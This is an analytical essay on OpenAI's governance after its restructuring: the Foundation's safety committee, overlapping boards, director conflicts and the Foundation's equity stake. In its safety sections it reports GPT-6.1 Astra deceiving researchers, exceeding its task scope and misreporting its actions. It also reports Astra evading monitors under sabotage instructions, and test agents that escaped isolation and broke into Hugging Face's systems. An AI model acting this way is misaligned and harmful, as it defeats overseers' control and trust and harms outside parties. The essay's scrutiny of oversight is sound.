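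The committee's power to go beyond the thresholds is most useful in a case like this, because the *Preparedness Framework* gave little guidance. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level, but rated Astra as Critical first. The coalition argued that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need". Somebody had to judge whether those safeguards were good enough without a standard written in advance.

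There were also reasons to hesitate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. But it was better at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authorised tasks, and OpenAI judged it safer overall. A committee that considered only the mission might have agreed, or might have asked for better monitoring first.

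Neither of these posts mentions the committee. It may well have reviewed the release, since that is part of its job. But when OpenAI publicly explained why it thought its most capable model was safe enough to release, it did not say whether the nonprofit had approved the release.

The committee may also have its own incentive to favour speed. The Foundation's warrant pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The committee's members would not personally receive the money, so their incentive is weaker than that of an executive who owns shares. But a charity's directors can still be tempted by the good they could do with a much larger endowment.

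On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

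Cancelling a model weeks before its launch is expensive, so the cancellation is good evidence that safety results can change OpenAI's commercial plans. It is evidence of nonprofit control only if the committee played a role in the decision, and that role is not publicly known. If the committee ordered the cancellation, this would be its most important known intervention. If managers acted on their own, the committee may still have influenced them, because they would have little reason to submit a model that would probably fail its final review. But managers could also have cancelled it to protect OpenAI's reputation, as managers at a company without a nonprofit parent might.

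A release is even harder to interpret than a cancellation, because it might follow a demanding review, a superficial one or none at all. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by stating when the committee reviewed each major release and whether it asked for changes.

### The Hugging Face incident

The committee's hardest challenge so far involved a research prototype that OpenAI meant only for internal use. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, mainly this prototype, had broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to an internal test of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI had tried to isolate the AI agents taking the test from the internet, and most of them from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

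Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied several of its private code repositories, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

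Warnings came well before the attack. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those that Not For Private Gain collected.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and unauthorised internet access |
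| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and a way to communicate |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
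| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI therefore took about nine days to discover that its models had broken into another company. The first message between agents had appeared almost ten weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is consistent with the timeline, but the team's alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

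OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Toner (2026), one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected something like this. The automated monitors that OpenAI already used to check the written reasoning of many of its models might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

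OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the warnings or had any part in the decision to resume testing. The committee probably did not know about the most important warning. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July 2026 did not know about the message board or understand how significant the communication was. Kolter has a right to the safety information that reaches the company's directors, but that would not help when a warning had not reached even the managers in charge of the response. McCauley had testified that the nonprofit's control depended on management keeping the board informed.

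The committee could have asked whether the safeguards on OpenAI's released models also applied to models being tested internally, even if directors cannot reasonably be expected to follow individual tests. Many of those safeguards did not apply in these tests. The committee's remit covers the company's safety practices in model development, so it was supposed to find gaps like this one. Outsiders have no record of what the committee asked, so they cannot tell whether it missed the gap or found it and accepted the company's reasons.

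Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, so a different form of governance might not have prevented the incident. But the coalition traced those cases to an outside vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests. OpenAI's was the only case in which staff had noticed the problem early and failed to fix it properly.

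The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and their effects. It also said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson repeating this three days later, after Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

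In its 26 August summary of its findings, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. These changes address the failures of May and June. But the summary does not mention the committee or include a rule for when staff must inform it, so the committee might still learn of the next warning only if managers decide to pass it on. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it told the committee about the earlier incidents and what the committee did in response.

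### Models used only inside the company

The main model in the Hugging Face incident would never have come before the committee for a release decision. The committee's strongest power is therefore of limited use if it does not cover models that OpenAI keeps internal.

The California Attorney General's memorandum can be read either way on whether the committee may stop a training run. The committee oversees model "development and deployment", and its approval right covers safety and security actions in both. Development plainly includes training and testing. But the only activity the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt is "the release of models or AI systems", and it describes the committee's powers as going "up to and including" such a halt. OpenAI could argue that stopping a training run would go further.

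The broader reading is more convincing. A right to approve development would mean very little if the committee could not refuse to approve a dangerous test. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards for Critical models during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and gives the committee oversight of decisions about safeguards. Still, it would be much better to state this power explicitly than to leave the committee to argue for it during an emergency.

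In practice, the committee also has no obvious point at which to object to internal work unless OpenAI creates one, whereas a release comes with a date, a set of test results and a final review. OpenAI has now created at least one such point by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any role for the committee in that evaluation.

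OpenAI has also shown that it can stop internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Neither this announcement nor *Path to Astra* credits the committee with the decision to pause or restart.

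Under the new monitoring system, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A committee cannot act that quickly, but this one could approve the rule, check that staff followed it, and decide whether work should restart after a serious incident.

Other safeguards are weaker for internal models, which makes the committee more important. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and European law. Breaking them can bring penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California. But according to Not For Private Gain, these rules mostly apply to models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the older *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal use. Altman's prediction of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 suggests that OpenAI might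 build one and keep it inside the company for several months. If it did, the committee might be the only body outside management with a clear duty to ask whether that was safe.

### Part-time directors

The committee's members are part-time directors with other responsibilities. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect them to oversee thousands of employees working on a fast-changing technology without help. It asked the Foundation to make the committee "more than a rubber stamp" by giving it full-time staff and expert consultants.

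Ten months later, the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but they worked on its grants and general operations. It also had no chief executive. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its commitment to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs. These findings date from early September, before the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

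Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated in testimony at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description left out the nonprofit's responsibility for overseeing safety.

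Taylor was asked about research, and the committee does not need its own laboratory to review the company's work. But he went beyond the question when he said that the company "ensures safety". If the chair sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, he may be less likely to push for staff to oversee the company.

The best reply to the staffing objection is that the committee can rely on OpenAI Group's own experts. Kolter described the company's safety teams to the court, including those working on safeguards, alignment and the *Preparedness Framework*. In their coverage of the trial, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The California memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

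This gives the committee access to much more expertise than it could hire, but that expertise is not independent. The company's managers decide these employees' pay and priorities, and the committee would often be asking the employees to find fault with their own or their colleagues' work. The employees can also make mistakes. If responders tell the committee that a test does not need to stop, as they advised internally on 27 June, the committee needs some way to check that advice.

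Outside experts can help. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated how the models behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report, but they began after the damage was done. A few full-time staff who answered only to the committee could read incident reports as they came in, question the people involved and bring the most serious cases to Kolter. They would cost very little compared with the Foundation's planned spending of at least $1 billion in a year.

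The Foundation's board could request such staff under the existing agreement, and OpenAI Group could not refuse if the request was reasonable. In early September, however, nine of the board's ten members were also directors of OpenAI Group, so they would be asking for closer scrutiny of a company they helped run.

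## Whether the nonprofit board is independent of the company

The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, veto a sale of the company and halt a dangerous model. The Foundation's board decides whether to use these powers, and most of its members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. On the day of the deal, Robert Weissman, co-president of the nonprofit Public Citizen, likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its company's interests. He called its control "illusory" because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

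Other critics rely more on the structure than on the record. The Foundation can act only through its directors, and nearly all of them also direct OpenAI Group. The people with the power to appoint and remove the company's directors are therefore mostly those same directors, and these critics argue that the power is a very weak check because people are bad at policing themselves.

### Who sits on the two boards

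The Foundation acts only through its directors, who choose their own successors. An attorney general can intervene from outside.

At the closing, the Foundation had nine directors, and all but Zico Kolter were also to serve on OpenAI Group's board. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* lists the other eight as Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers resigned three weeks after the closing, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (2025).

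In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY, were joining both its board and the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September, but not the company's.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on OpenAI Group's board | Nonprofit-only |
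|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 (closing) | 9 | 8 | 1 (Kolter) |
| 19 November 2025 (Summers leaves) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 (Vélez and Vince join) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 (Christiano joins) | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The restructuring agreements required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about seven weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published at the end of that year, counted the same eleven directors and called the appointment "the bare minimum". OpenAI originally seemed to promise a little more. Its description of its structure said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board. That would have left six of eight directors serving on both boards. Instead, after adding two shared directors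 in July, OpenAI appointed a new person to the Foundation's board alone, so nine of eleven directors now serve on both.

A majority of eleven is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of the nine shared directors to win a vote. The Foundation's original bylaws also let the directors remove a fellow director without cause. If that rule still applies, the nine shared directors could replace both of them, as long as the Foundation still had two nonprofit-only directors.

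However, the only two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board both sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. The Foundation has its most direct power over the company through this committee.

### Two duties in one person

Directors who sit on both boards must serve only the mission when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for OpenAI Group they must balance the mission against other interests, except on safety and security matters.

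Suppose OpenAI Group has a model ready to sell, and a director who also sits on the Foundation's board has to decide whether to support a three-month delay that would cost $1 billion in revenue. If the delay is proposed because the model sometimes evades its monitors, this is a safety issue. She must then ignore the lost revenue on both boards, so her duties to the company and the Foundation do not conflict.

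Now suppose the model is safe in that sense but likely to put many call centre workers out of a job, and the delay would give governments time to prepare. This is probably not a safety issue under the company's certificate. At OpenAI Group's meeting, she can weigh the workers' interests against the $1 billion and vote to launch. At the Foundation's meeting an hour later, she can consider the $1 billion only if it would help the mission. If she decides there that a delay would have been better for humanity, the Foundation cannot order one, because none of its vetoes covers the decision. It can only try to persuade or replace the directors who voted for the launch, including her.

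The certificate removes the legal conflict on safety, where the Foundation has a veto, but not on other questions, where the Foundation can do little except replace people.

At OpenAI, the charity's purpose may require it to give up profit that belongs mostly to other people. Other companies with a charitable parent mostly avoid this problem. Fried and Reiter discuss the American chocolate company Hershey, where a charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes and appoints all the directors. The trustees must keep money flowing to the school, which is also good for Hershey's other investors. Mozilla, which OpenAI's lawyers offered as a comparison in 2025, has no outside investors.

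The law puts little pressure on directors who sit on both boards to favour the company. Fried and Reiter point out that a director of OpenAI Group could give profit a weight of only 20% and still meet the balancing duty. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of it can sue over that duty, and directors without a personal conflict of interest would not have to pay damages even if they lost. Directors who follow the mission on safety issues have no liability. If shared directors lean toward the company, the reason will probably be whom they work with and what they spend their time on, not fear of a lawsuit.

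The restructuring agreements deal with dual loyalties mainly through training. Directors on both boards must take a yearly course on their two duties, taught by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course may help a director notice a conflict, but it doesn't remove the conflict, and one of the teachers works for the company. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, who could advise it when its interests differ from the company's.

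Directors with a conflict of interest ordinarily abstain. This works when only a minority have the conflict, as the 2019 rules ensured for directors with a financial stake in the business. If all nine directors who sit on both boards abstained from a decision about OpenAI Group, Kolter and Christiano would have to make it alone.

### Whether directors police themselves

Having the same directors govern a nonprofit and its company does not always prevent oversight. In 2023 a single board governed both OpenAI's charity and its business, and it still dismissed Altman, one of its own members. But those directors owed a duty only to the mission, whereas the nine directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards also have a duty to a company with outside investors.

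Since then, the clearest evidence that the nonprofit restrains the company has come from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally requested two delays. His testimony partly answers the complaint Weissman had made six months earlier. It offers little support for overlapping boards, because the committee's chair is not on the company's board, though the other members at the time sat on both boards and presumably supported the requests.

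Outside safety, the public record contains no case of the Foundation making OpenAI Group change course. This is weaker evidence against the board's independence than it seems, because boards usually settle disagreements in private. According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's independent directors and Unilever resolved their conflicts privately for about two decades before the public fight over sales in Israel. An outsider in 2015 might have concluded that those directors had no real power.

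Journalists have also questioned how independent the directors are of Altman. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as "virtually identical" and wrote that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman", though it gave no examples. If that is right, separating the boards would not be enough to check Altman, because directors who served only on the nonprofit's board could also defer to him.

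### OpenAI's case for shared directors

OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success "advance together". It has not explained this reasoning at length, but there is a serious argument for the overlap.

Directors who sit on both boards see the company's budgets, contracts and product plans early enough to bring up the mission before a decision is made. A separate Foundation board would hear about many decisions afterwards and depend on managers to explain them. The 2023 board already doubted what Altman was telling it, and a more distant board would have even more trouble finding out what was happening. Two separate boards might also fight in public, forcing employees and investors to choose between them.

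Overlap between the boards may also bring the mission closer to the company's daily business. The Foundation no longer manages the business, but nine of its directors still help run it as members of the company's board. Fried and Reiter suggest that directors who sat only on OpenAI Group's board might feel more "psychological distance" from the Foundation's mission and give it less weight. Separating the boards, as some critics want, could therefore be worse for the mission than the present overlap.

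This argument supports putting Foundation directors on the company's board, but not having so few directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation could remove four of its nine shared directors from OpenAI Group's board. Six of its eleven directors would then serve only the nonprofit, and five would still serve on both boards.

Those four would still be able to follow the company's affairs. OpenAI's two nonprofit-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, already attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers, so they can hear the discussions without taking on a duty to shareholders. Extending this arrangement to other nonprofit-only directors is the best answer to OpenAI's worry about fragmentation.

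The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported worry among leaders of charities and foundations that the structure blurred the line between philanthropy and corporate power. By then the Foundation was the largest nonprofit in the United States by assets. It both makes grants and oversees a company, so directors who sit on both boards could be tempted to spend its money in ways that help the company. Not For Private Gain cited RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, as a possible example. The Foundation became a founding partner in June 2026, whereas Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their partnerships from their businesses. The cause is well within the Foundation's purpose, so this isn't evidence of misuse, but a more independent board might have asked why OpenAI Group wasn't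 paying.

### What "independent" means

OpenAI says that all the directors listed in its description of its structure are independent except Altman. The restructuring agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent. Under the definition Fried and Reiter quote, an independent director is not an employee or manager and, "in the determination of the PBC Board", has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

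The company's board therefore decides whether its own members are independent. The definition also doesn't require separation from the company. Taylor can count as an independent director of the Foundation while chairing OpenAI Group's board and owing a duty to its shareholders. The term "independent directors" on OpenAI's website mainly means that they do not work for Altman, though readers could easily assume it means that they are independent of the business they oversee.

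The 2019 rules relied less on the board's judgment of its own members' independence, because whether a director owned a stake in the partnership was a matter of fact. But they left a large gap, because a director with no stake in OpenAI could still own shares in one of its suppliers.

The agreements also require OpenAI Group to have a conflict of interest policy and three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details. The coalition asked OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, to publish its standard for independence and name the directors who meet it.

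### The directors' business interests

The Musk trial produced more concrete evidence about whether the board is independent. The table lists connections that the *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain have described for five of the nine shared directors.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | More than $2 billion of stakes in about nine companies, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy | The companies do business with OpenAI, and Helion has been in talks to sell it electricity |
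| D'Angelo | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | Cerebras has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI |
| Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI company | Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" |
| Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Vince | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is a customer |

Altman and Brockman also own shares in Cerebras, which signed its contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements. The *Report Card* calls all this "a pattern of self-dealing". In May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

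"Self-dealing" is a strong term for the whole list. A contract with Cerebras might be good for OpenAI even though some of OpenAI's directors profit from it. The usual safeguard is for those directors to disclose their interest and leave the decision to others, but the *Report Card* does not report whether Altman and D'Angelo did so. OpenAI describes Taylor and D'Angelo as independent, so it apparently does not think their outside interests disqualify them.

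The five connections also differ in how they might affect a director's judgment. Someone who owns shares in Cerebras benefits when OpenAI buys more computing power, which usually means building larger models sooner. Altman reportedly received no shares in OpenAI Group at the recapitalization. If so, much of his visible financial interest in the company's decisions is through its suppliers, and he could gain from a contract that was bad for both the Foundation and investors. Investors have their own reasons to stop such conflicts and may do more about them than the Foundation will.

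A customer's interests are less obvious. Vélez and Vince run very large banks that want OpenAI's products to be cheap, reliable and available early. Low prices reduce OpenAI's profits, and wanting reliability may favour caution, but wanting early access does not. Because the banks are so large, a contract with OpenAI may matter little to either man personally. I would not put much weight on these two connections alone.

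These ties matter more in combination than individually. Not For Private Gain described a majority of the directors as "entangled with OpenAI's business" and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement for an independent majority. Five of OpenAI Group's nine directors appear in the table. A formal breach would still be very hard to prove, because the agreements let the board decide which directors are independent. The better criticism is that the attorneys general accepted terms under which the directors judge their own independence.

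### The appointments of 2026

The new directors are some evidence of what the existing board thinks it needs. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links the July appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and was once its chief risk officer, while Vélez was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Their experience is useful to a company preparing to sell shares.

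In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation also cited the two appointees' charitable work in health care, education and the arts, but did not mention any experience with AI safety. The Foundation gave two of its board seats to people whose qualifications mainly suit the company, as one would expect if the directors think of the two boards as one.

Christiano is a very different choice. According to the OpenAI Foundation, from 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on testing advanced models. He still holds a government post, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He was one of the first trustees of the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors.

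Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4% risk that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI within a year, and a 15% risk within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his decision to join the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

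Someone who publishes that on the day of his appointment is unlikely to defer to management out of politeness. The *Report Card* suspected a "PR move", which is plausible because OpenAI was facing an outcry over the Hugging Face incident at the time. But a director appointed for publicity has the same vote and access to information as any other. He could also do a lot of damage by resigning in protest, which gives him some influence beyond his one vote in eleven.

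Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The board he joined is still hard to judge by that standard because OpenAI discloses little about what the safety committee decides.

### Amoral drift

Even directors with no conflicts might slowly give way to commercial pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls this process "amoral drift" and concludes that it may be "inevitable". Fried and Reiter summarise the note and similar work by other scholars, but they think the opposite danger has received too little attention.

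According to the theory, directors who protect a mission gain nothing in particular by doing it well. A company can tie its managers' pay to its share price, but it can't tie directors' pay to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure that. Directors also face pressure from groups the company depends on. Investors can refuse to provide the next round of money, and a partner such as Microsoft can use its contracts. A founder whom investors and staff admire can threaten to leave, and so can employees who own shares. The note calls these employees "superstakeholders" because they are likely to care more about profit than about the social mission.

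Much of OpenAI's history fits this account. Employees and investors reversed Altman's dismissal in five days, and investors made their funding conditional on a restructuring that removed the profit caps. Anthropic has also relaxed a safety commitment. Fried and Reiter note that in February 2026 it said it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good.

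Some of the record fits the drift theory less well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, and paused part of its training in August, at considerable cost. Drift is also hard to test, because a supporter can count every release as evidence for it and every delay as a sign that it has not gone far yet. Better evidence against it would be a series of expensive decisions that the Foundation forced on unwilling managers. Even the two formal delays may not be examples of this, since Kolter testified that the company had not pushed back against the committee's requests.

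### Directors who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that drift could happen, but they argue that directors like the Foundation's, whom they call "guardians", might instead do too much, as at Ben & Jerry's and in Altman's dismissal. They trace both risks to the same lack of accountability, since nobody can reward guardians for serving the mission well or stop them from serving it recklessly.

Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk. The same people still control the business through the Foundation's vetoes and their seats on OpenAI Group's board. The safety committee's veto might also cover many AI projects, because many involve some question of safety or security. They conclude that, apart from the removal of the profit cap, the new structure is "very similar" to the old one.

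Fried and Reiter treat the overlap between the boards as proof that the nonprofit's directors are still in charge, whereas OpenAI's critics treat it as proof that the company has captured them. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are asking different questions. Fried and Reiter mainly ask, on behalf of investors, whether anything prevents the directors from sacrificing profit. The critics ask whether anything will make the directors sacrifice profit when the mission requires it. The answer to both questions could be no, and it probably is for most decisions outside safety.

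Fried and Reiter probably understate how much it matters that directors must now at least consider shareholders' interests in most business decisions. A determined board could still put the mission first, but a board that preferred profit would now have a respectable legal reason for choosing it.

Anthropic added its kill switch to guard against overreach. It lets shareholders, without the trustees' consent, change the trust that appoints most of the company's directors. As of May 2026, the company had not published the exact majority required, which was to rise over time as its technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter expect that investors would rarely use the switch, least of all when humanity was really in danger, because they would fear public criticism. Its main effect would be to make the trustees and their appointees hesitate to do anything that investors considered unreasonable.

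In other respects, Anthropic's trustees have much less power than the OpenAI Foundation's board, but also far fewer ties to the company. None of the directors they had appointed was also a trustee, and the trust had no financial stake in Anthropic. But the trust could not veto a merger, and its purposes include shareholders' returns as well as the public benefit, so its trustees never have to ignore profit.

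A kill switch would make OpenAI's structure safer for investors, but it would also weaken the nonprofit's control, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. A kill switch may be less useful to Anthropic's outside investors now than it was in May. Since the November listing, Anthropic's founders have had a narrow majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the same votes count toward changing the trust, no majority can change it without the support of some of the founders.

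Fried and Reiter expect drift to be the more likely problem at OpenAI in the short run. Nearly all the directors who dismissed Altman have left, and their replacements were presumably chosen to behave differently. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI's models would do less to protect the public. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. Directors who sit on both boards also have some reason to value profit, because the charity they help govern receives part of it.

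Future members of the Foundation's board may have quite different views from the present ones, which is a risk for investors. When Unilever agreed to an independent board at Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the first members had served quietly on the old board, and nobody expected their successors to start a fight over Israel two decades later. The board kept its power until late 2025, when a new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, and the former directors have challenged the changes in court. No investor in OpenAI could impose such changes on the Foundation's board. For now, the nine directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards have more than enough votes to choose the Foundation's future directors.

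## The Foundation's equity stake and what it gave up

The Foundation exchanged its old rights for shares, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. It gave up managing the business and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. If AGI turned out to be as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected in 2019, those profits would have been most of the total. OpenAI defends the terms by noting that the Foundation's directors approved the exchange unanimously. Eight of the nine directors were also about to join the board of the company that issued the shares.

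### The 26% stake and the warrant

At the closing, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at $500 billion. The stake is made up of ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with other shareholders'.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a fixed price. That price is about ten times the share price at the closing, and the warrant expires after 15 years. OpenAI has not published the exact price or the number of shares the warrant covers.

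Suppose the share price was $100 at the closing and the fixed price is $1,000. If shares trade at $900 when the warrant expires in 2040, the warrant is worthless, because nobody would pay $1,000 for them. If they trade at $2,000, the Foundation gains $1,000 on every share the warrant covers. OpenAI writes that the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price exceeds the fixed price, which suggests that the Foundation will take its gain in new shares without having to pay cash. For each share covered, it would then receive a fifth of a share at a price of $1,250, half a share at $2,000, and three-quarters of a share at $4,000.

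The target applies to the share price, so OpenAI Group cannot reach it just by selling more shares. The price would have to grow by about 17% a year for 15 years.

It is less clear when the Foundation can collect. OpenAI's description refers to the share price at expiration. Taylor wrote in the deal announcement that the Foundation would gain ownership as the company "reaches a valuation milestone", which might happen much sooner. Not For Private Gain also assumes OpenAI Group could reach the target at any time within the 15 years.

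The best public clue to the warrant's size is the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which values its interests in OpenAI Group at about $167 billion at the end of that year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), $140.2 billion of this was equity. The other $26.8 billion, about a sixth of the total, was rights to shares, presumably the warrant, which may never pay anything.

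The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing such rights, gives a rough estimate of how many shares the warrant covers. The estimate depends heavily on volatility, or how much the share price is likely to swing. Assuming an interest rate of 4.5%, no dividends and volatility of 40% a year, the right to buy one share would be worth about 23% of the share's price, and $26.8 billion would correspond to roughly 22% of the company's shares. With volatility of 60%, the right would be worth about 52% of the share's price, and the warrant would cover about 10% of the company. The Foundation may have valued its rights in some other way, so the true number could lie outside this range.

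### Dilution and Microsoft's stake

The Foundation's percentage stake has fallen since the closing because OpenAI Group has issued shares to others, but the stake is now worth much more. On 27 February 2026 the company announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, which is a little under 25% of $730 billion.

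The round eventually reached $122 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall to about 21% once OpenAI Group had issued them all. But $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that money, the Foundation's stake would be about 22%.

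| Date | Valuation of OpenAI Group | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | About $130 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | Not published | Not published | $140.2 billion |
| 27 February 2026, before the new money | $730 billion | Just under 25% (calculated) | More than $180 billion |
| 31 March 2026, after the round | $852 billion | 21–22% (calculated) | More than $180 billion |
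| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21–22% (calculated) | About $270 billion (calculated) |

A list of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated online in April 2026 implied less dilution, giving the Foundation 25.8%. However, MEXC's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out* (2026) reported that the list was apparently a reconstruction based on public filings and data on private share sales. A 25.8% stake would also have been worth about $220 billion, well above the figure OpenAI had given a few weeks earlier.

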